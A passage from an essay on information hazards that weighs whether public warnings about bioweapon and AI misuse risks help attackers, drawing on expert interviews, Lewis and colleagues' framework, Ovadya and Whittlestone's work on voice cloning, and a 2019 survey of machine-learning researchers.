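The advocates of openness complained mainly about what secrecy did to their own side. One had struggled, on entering the field, to find out what problem they were supposed to solve. Another pointed to companies that make DNA to order and have to judge whether a customer's sequence is dangerous. The government tells them about only some of the sequences that worry it, so they may not recognise a dangerous order. A third said that a few people had gained a great deal of influence by holding secrets. When this expert could check those people's reasoning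 on other subjects, they made too many mistakes to deserve that much trust. Keeping a threat assessment secret also prevents outsiders from correcting its errors.

The expert who mentioned DNA orders also thought that exotic stories inspire attackers more than facts do. Someone tempted by the claim that a person in a garage could kill a billion people in two months may lose interest on learning that the work would take years, cost a lot and probably end in arrest. Leitenberg made a similar complaint about American officials, and al-Qaeda's memo gives this view some support.

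The most cautious expert worried about attention hazards by name, would choose audiences carefully, and didn't want biosecurity to become a popular movement. This expert compared biosecurity with the early 1940s, and said that the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was among the best-kept secrets then. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because scientists and newspapers had openly discussed uranium explosives in 1939 and 1940. Governments were hiding their belief that they could build a bomb in time for the war, which is closer to the kind of signal Bostrom feared.

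These disagreements rest partly on whether warnings give attackers usable ideas they didn't already have. One advocate of openness argued that a capable adversary will already have read the literature, while an incapable one couldn't use a new idea. If so, warnings add little risk. But this overlooks people who could carry out an idea they would never have thought of themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe worry most about this group, and AI may be enlarging it. Another expert admitted to having no good numbers on how hard malicious people are likely to try, and it seems nobody else has them either.

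### Two frameworks, and a survey

Lewis and his co-authors offer a way to decide such cases. Sharing an easily discovered danger is fairly safe if the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, because they probably know about it already. It can be risky if there are many unsophisticated adversaries, since many of them would never have worked it out. Commey's equation led to much the same advice for AI.

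They add that most dangerous projects need several pieces of information, and that the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to reveal. A piece can also become more dangerous if the technique it depends on gets cheaper. They think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more damage than overestimating it. The botulinum case fits that rule poorly, and they use it themselves to show that excessive caution also does harm.

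Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to look for options between secrecy and full publication, such as checking who is asking for data or publishing a finding without spelling out how someone might misuse it. Technical jargon and the need for unwritten laboratory know-how also keep amateurs out, but they warned in 2018 that these barriers might not last as science became more accessible. Chatbots have since made jargon a much weaker barrier, though Hong's trial suggests that the need for laboratory know-how is still a fairly strong one. Four of the five co-authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, so their agreement with him isn't independent support for his ideas.

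Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, brought the same questions to AI. Their main example is voice cloning, which criminals can use to impersonate people on the telephone. Researchers can reduce the attention hazard by being careful about what they tell journalists about misuse. But unless the public is worried, telephone companies may not make it harder to fake a caller's number, and social media platforms may not build tools to detect cloned voices. Silence can therefore leave people exposed to criminals who already know about voice cloning.

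Ovadya and Whittlestone also divide the route from a capability to its regular misuse into stages: criminals have to notice the capability, believe in it, turn it into something usable, and find it profitable. A scammer who has noticed voice cloning may still have to convince a boss that it is worth the money, and could use an authoritative warning to make the case. The people on criminal forums who tried AI and gave up mostly failed at the later stages. Ovadya and Whittlestone call the whole process an "access ratchet" because it is hard to reverse once a technology is easy to use and profitable to misuse. On that view, silence is most useful early and protects little once misuse is routine.

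The two of them laid out considerations but tested none. They also listed the dangers of restricting research, including concentrating power in a few laboratories and causing panic by making an advance seem more threatening than it is.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those invited, 524 responded, or about one in six. A strong majority thought institutions should review research for possible harms before publishing it. This suggests Ovadya and Whittlestone's caution wasn't unusual in their field, at least among people willing to answer a survey about ethics. But the question was about research papers, and the answers predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what AI researchers would now advise someone who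 wants to warn a government or the public.
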